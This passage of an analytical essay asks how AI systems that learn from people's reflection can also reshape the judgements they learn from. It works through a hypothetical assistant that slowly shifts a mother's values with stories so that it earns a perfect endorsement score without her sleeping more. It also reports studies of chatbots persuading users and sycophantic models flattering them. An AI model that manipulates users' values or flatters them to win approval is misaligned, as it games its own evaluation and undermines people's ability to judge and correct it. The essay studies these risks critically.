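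*d*(60 − *d*),

which is highest at 30 minutes. If the present feed would simply continue, the platform already has its 60 and would lose by accepting any delay, so the rule gives zero minutes. The result depends on what happens if talks fail, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accordingly say that the parties may need an "originally fair bargaining position". They also consider the more demanding requirement that nobody could reasonably reject the standard.

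The calculation also counted a longer delay as a benefit to users. Ruth would agree with that on Sunday, but at one in the morning she would count each extra minute as a harm. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which looks for ways to approximate an ideal agreement using few resources, assumes that the agreement should maximise mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare. With that aim, the negotiators need to know which of Ruth's preferences to count before they can tell what benefits her. The paper mentions other possible aims, including a solution that nobody could reasonably reject, but that aim requires a view of what is reasonable.

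Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people have not agreed on standards, a system could follow those they would agree on. This saves time and is probably harmless for routine matters. For disputed matters, it requires extrapolation again, since someone must specify how informed and reasonable the imaginary negotiators are. If AI systems negotiate on people's behalf, someone must also assess those systems, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists how to assess their integrity among its open research questions.

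An advantage of actual negotiation is that Sunday Ruth and night-time Ruth could both help set the rule for locks without either having to prove that she was the real one. They might settle on ten minutes, try it for a month and then change it. Their agreement could give the assistant permission to act, though it would not show what Ruth truly values.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) supports keeping these matters apart. It argues that human values do not define a unique, unchanging target, and that we should judge alignment relative to a stated target that people can test. The ten-minute rule is such a target, because anyone with a stopwatch could check whether the assistant keeps to it. The paper treats choosing the target as a separate, normative problem, and changes in the target as another separate problem.

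Ruth can correct a bad rule only if she can still recognise it as bad. But after years, she may judge the rule by habits and expectations she acquired from using the assistant.

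## When the learning system shapes the person who judges

Suppose Ruth's assistant asks her every few months whether she is happy with the ten-minute lock, and adjusts to her answers. After three years, she says she is happy with it. The lock may work well, or the assistant may have changed what she expects of an evening. Any system that learns from people's reflection faces this problem if it also influences how they reflect.

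### A score taken from the final state

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems change what people want, and propose limits on how they may do it. In their model, a person's preferences form layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, and change as she uses the system. The system tries to improve her well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call "meta-preferences". They take this idea from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes permissible changes in preference from manipulation.

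One constraint is reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole course of a person's interaction with the system, and *F* her preferences at the end of it. The constraint is

*D*(τ; *F*) ≤ ε,

where *D* is her dissatisfaction with τ, judged from *F*, and ε is the most that the designers will tolerate. *D* is high if she would now prefer some readily available change to what happened. The aim is sensible, because people often regret what they enjoyed and are later glad of what they found hard. But the score relies on the kind of approval that the treated and the indoctrinated Susan each gave to her own state.

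An example shows how a system could exploit this. Let *v* be the value that Ruth, on reflection, places on a night of scrolling, and 1 − *v* the value she places on a night of sleep. At first *v* is 0.3. The assistant leaves the feed open for 100 nights, and she scrolls every night. If *v* stays at 0.3, she values each night of sleep 0.4 more than a night of scrolling, so *D* is 40.

Now suppose the assistant also shows her, every evening, a true story about a mother who treasures her late hours alone, and each story raises *v* by 0.004. After 100 nights *v* is 0.7. Looking back, Ruth thinks scrolling was the better choice every time, so *D* is 0 and the assistant has a perfect score, although she has slept no more than before.

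### Whether the other constraints exclude it

Kanwal and Tran did not intend reflective endorsement to work alone. Their other four constraints give mixed results here.

| Constraint | What it limits | Result for the story-telling assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between layers of preference | Passes more easily than leaving her alone |
| Bounded influence | Distance from her preferences under a baseline policy | Fails, if the baseline leaves *v* at 0.3 |
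| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual error | Passes, if the stories do not mislead her |
| Empowerment | Loss of future options when her preferences are uncertain | Unclear |

Suppose the strength of Ruth's urge to scroll is 0.8, and we measure her inner conflict each night by the gap between this urge and *v*. If nothing changes, the gap stays at 0.5 and the total over 100 nights is 50. The stories reduce the total to about 30 by bringing her values closer to her urge. An assistant that instead weakened the urge by 0.004 a night would also reduce the total to about 30, so the coherence constraint cannot distinguish changing her values from weakening her urge.

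Bounded influence does exclude the stories. If designers allow *v* to move at most 0.1 from the baseline, the assistant must stop after about 25 nights, when Ruth would still rather have slept. But the result depends on the baseline. If the ordinary feed would have raised *v* to 0.65, the stories account for a difference of only 0.05, and the assistant passes. The limit would also block a good evening class that moved *v* by more than 0.1.

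The formula can also miss influence because it compares only expected preferences. An assistant could toss a coin and move *v* to 0.55 on heads or 0.05 on tails. The expected value would still be 0.3, so the measured influence would be zero, even though Ruth's values would change either way. Designers could fix this by comparing the full distribution of possible outcomes.

Epistemic integrity covers factual errors but not moral disagreement. The assistant would violate it if the stories led Ruth to overestimate how many mothers are glad of their late nights. It could avoid the violation by telling her the true proportion and continuing with the stories.

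When a system is unsure what a person wants, empowerment requires it to protect her options, including her ability to revise her own values. This constraint comes closest to describing the capacity to judge, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it. The constraint also weakens as the system becomes more confident. By the hundredth night, Ruth's urges and values nearly agree, so the assistant has less reason to be cautious just when its influence has succeeded.

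Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. Requiring it throughout would exclude the stories, because Ruth disapproves of scrolling for the first 49 nights. It would also exclude treating Susan, who rejects treatment at the start. They present their proposal as a sketch and leave the baseline, the measures and the limits open. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough for addiction, where a person may need help to change course. So for someone like Ruth, designers must already have a view about which changes are improvements.

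### Learning from a guided dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that talks with a person to help her work out what she values, then learns from the conversation. In their first study, participants judged whether a blue agent behaved "respectfully" as it gathered apples on a small grid where four agents each owned an orchard.

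1. The system chose a varied set of examples, and the participant explained whether the agent was respectful in each.
2. A language model guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others. If she had mentioned only trespassing, for instance, it might ask whether picking up garbage mattered.
3. She responded, and if her idea of respect had changed, she could go through the examples again.
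4. The system asked her about a new example that it was especially unsure how to classify.
5. The language model used the whole conversation to predict her verdicts on other cases.

The first study had 21 participants and the second had nine, all recruited from the University of Waterloo. Participants in the second study decided what a self-driving car should do when it would harm someone whether or not it swerved. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 cases. Blair and colleagues compared their system with a similar one that collected explanations of examples but did not engage the participant in reflection.

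In the first study, the reflective system's balanced accuracy, which weights respectful and disrespectful cases equally, was 68 percent, against 59 percent for the other system. In the second, its accuracy was 65 percent against 53 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement was 5 to 13 percentage points in the first study and 4 to 27 in the second, so the size of the second gain is very uncertain.

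Reflection did not always predict people's answers best. Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 30 labels from each participant. Their accuracy was only 59 percent in the first study but 79 percent in the second, well above that of the reflective system, which needed only six examples per person.

The results show that a record of someone's reflection helps to predict her later answers. But participants labelled the cases only after the dialogue, so the results do not show that the system had identified what she valued beforehand. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. Suppose a participant changes her verdict on four of twenty cases because the system mentioned garbage. A model given the conversation may get all four right, while a model without it gets them wrong. The conversation then improves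 accuracy by 20 percentage points, but only by helping the model predict a change that the system caused.

Blair and colleagues regard such changes as a benefit because they think people construct their preferences by reflecting. They may be right about the participant who had overlooked the garbage. In the first study, a network trained on all the participants' labels did no better than chance, so the dialogue did not push everyone toward one definition. But we can't tell good reflection from bad by how accurately a model predicts people's answers. If the system had persuaded people that an agent is respectful whenever it moves left, their answers would have been easy to predict.

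Researchers could find out how much the dialogue changed people by collecting labels before it as well as after. They would still need some other way to decide which set of labels showed better judgement.

### How far conversation with AI moves people

A system can shift people's values even when told not to take sides. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner likes the current city. Participants completed a values questionnaire after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it.

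Compared with the readers, people who had a conversation shifted toward personal aims and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The difference had disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI. People who had a conversation also spent a median of about four minutes longer on the second stage, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift.

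The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral eight actions were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. For four of the actions, a chatbot spent five minutes arguing for a more lenient or a stricter view, depending on the person's first rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

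Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the average rating for actions on which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 6.8. The chatbot had also urged 26 of them to be stricter about some actions, and their average rating for those actions rose from 3.2 to 4.7. Ratings of the other four actions did not change significantly. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle of the scale anyway, and the chatbot pushed in that direction unless the first rating was exactly in the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

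In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either readily took their side or did not. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more. Some of them may have been in the right, but flattery had an even larger effect in a related experiment that used invented conflicts in which most people thought the user was wrong.

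*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among these experiments to showing a system that produces approval of itself. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. After five minutes, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had first wanted.

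Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. Among people assigned to impersonal topics, neither share changed much.

This is weaker than brainwashing. Talking to a human stranger also made people more willing to choose a human, and those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so some of them may have corrected a mistaken belief. Repeated use may also make people more receptive to advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), uptake of a chatbot's advice rose slightly over successive sessions (d = 0.08), whether or not the chatbot was personalised.

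### Predicting what Ruth would have valued without the system

One safeguard is to compare Ruth's present values with those she would have had without the assistant. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests this idea on simulated users. The researchers trained a model on records of users' choices to predict how preferences would change under a different recommender. To approximate having no recommender, they used one that showed items at random. They penalised a recommender for moving users' preferences away from their initial ones and from those they would have developed under the random recommender.

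The penalty lowered the value of the recommended items from 7.49 to 5.28 when judged by users' current preferences, but raised it from −1.09 to 4.57 when judged by the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. The unpenalised recommender had therefore satisfied users partly by changing their preferences.

To infer preferences from choices, Carroll and colleagues had to assume a rule connecting the two, an assumption about the planner. Their method worked fairly well even when this rule was somewhat wrong, but they showed this only in simulations where they knew the users' true preferences. With real people, a company could get better evidence by withholding the assistant from a random group for several months. That would show the assistant's average effect, but not what Ruth would have come to value without it.

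The safeguard assumes that a person's judgment is sound, or at least safer to rely on, when the system has not influenced it. That is doubtful for Ruth, who was already scrolling until two before she had an assistant. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless ones. It could also discourage the assistant from helping her overcome a compulsion.

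*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains language models on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to stand in for people of each period, lets an AI system influence them, and compares the results with the values in real historical texts. The score rewards closeness to later centuries, on the assumption that people's moral judgement has generally improved. That is plausible for slavery, but we can't assume that Ruth's views next year will be better than her views now.

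### Having someone else guide her reflection

Ruth could talk through her evenings with her sister instead of the assistant. This would partly address the worry behind Williams's Critical Theory test, because her approval of the assistant would no longer depend on the assistant's questions. She may need her sister's help, since people do not reliably notice this kind of influence. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about cats and dogs.

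Another company's chatbot may be a poor substitute for the sister. Rahman and colleagues found that all three companies' models moved people's values in much the same direction. If Claude and Gemini both led Ruth to approve of her evenings, the second approval might add little evidence to the first.

Human guides have influence too, as Shi and colleagues' experiment showed. Ruth's sister may think all phones are a waste of time, and a friend who scrolls every night may want company. Ruth could talk to both. If she reached the same conclusion after each conversation, it would be harder to attribute to either person's influence.

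This safeguard assumes that Ruth can still judge well enough to respond to a different guide, such as her sister, and that the guide will help her judge without steering her. If Ruth has spent years with the assistant, she may repeat its reasons to her sister and feel that she has reflected independently. To tell whether the sister is helping or steering, we again need to distinguish education from manipulation. We can at least check whether the sister gives Ruth ways to test what she is told, such as keeping a diary of her nights and moods.

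### Testing her judgement on unrelated tasks

Ruth could also take a test before she starts using the assistant and again a year later. As with her forty predictions, none of the questions would be about her phone. If she had become much worse at predicting how she would feel the next day, she would have reason to distrust her recent approval of the assistant, whatever she thought about late nights.

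The test would need more than those forty predictions. If her accuracy fell from 80 to 60 percent, she would expect 16 correct answers out of twenty before and 12 out of twenty after, a difference that could easily be luck. By the usual statistical standard, she would need about eighty predictions before and eighty after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall.

The safeguard works only if damage to the judging capacity is general, so that it shows up in matters the system did not target. Teng and colleagues found a narrower effect. The chatbot changed people's ratings of the actions it discussed but not of the others, and even its effect on how severely they would punish the same actions was limited and inconsistent. A test on unrelated questions would have missed this influence. It could also miss the story-telling assistant's influence, since the assistant changes what Ruth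 values without making her worse at predicting things.

The timing of the test also matters. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had disappeared by the next task, so a test the following week would not detect it. But if Ruth had cancelled her lock right after the conversation, it would still be off a week later.

A poor result would not prove that the assistant was responsible, because something else in Ruth's life, such as a new baby or a harder job, might have caused it. A comparison group would help separate the assistant's effect from these other causes. If the result were good, that would remove one reason for discounting her new values, though it would not show that they were better than her old ones.

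All three safeguards work better if Ruth prepares before the assistant has had much influence on her. She could take the first test, choose the people she would want to consult, and write down why she wants the lock. If she later changes her mind, she and her sister can go through those reasons one by one. Some will be factual, such as "I snap at my daughter after a late night," and they can check whether those are still true.
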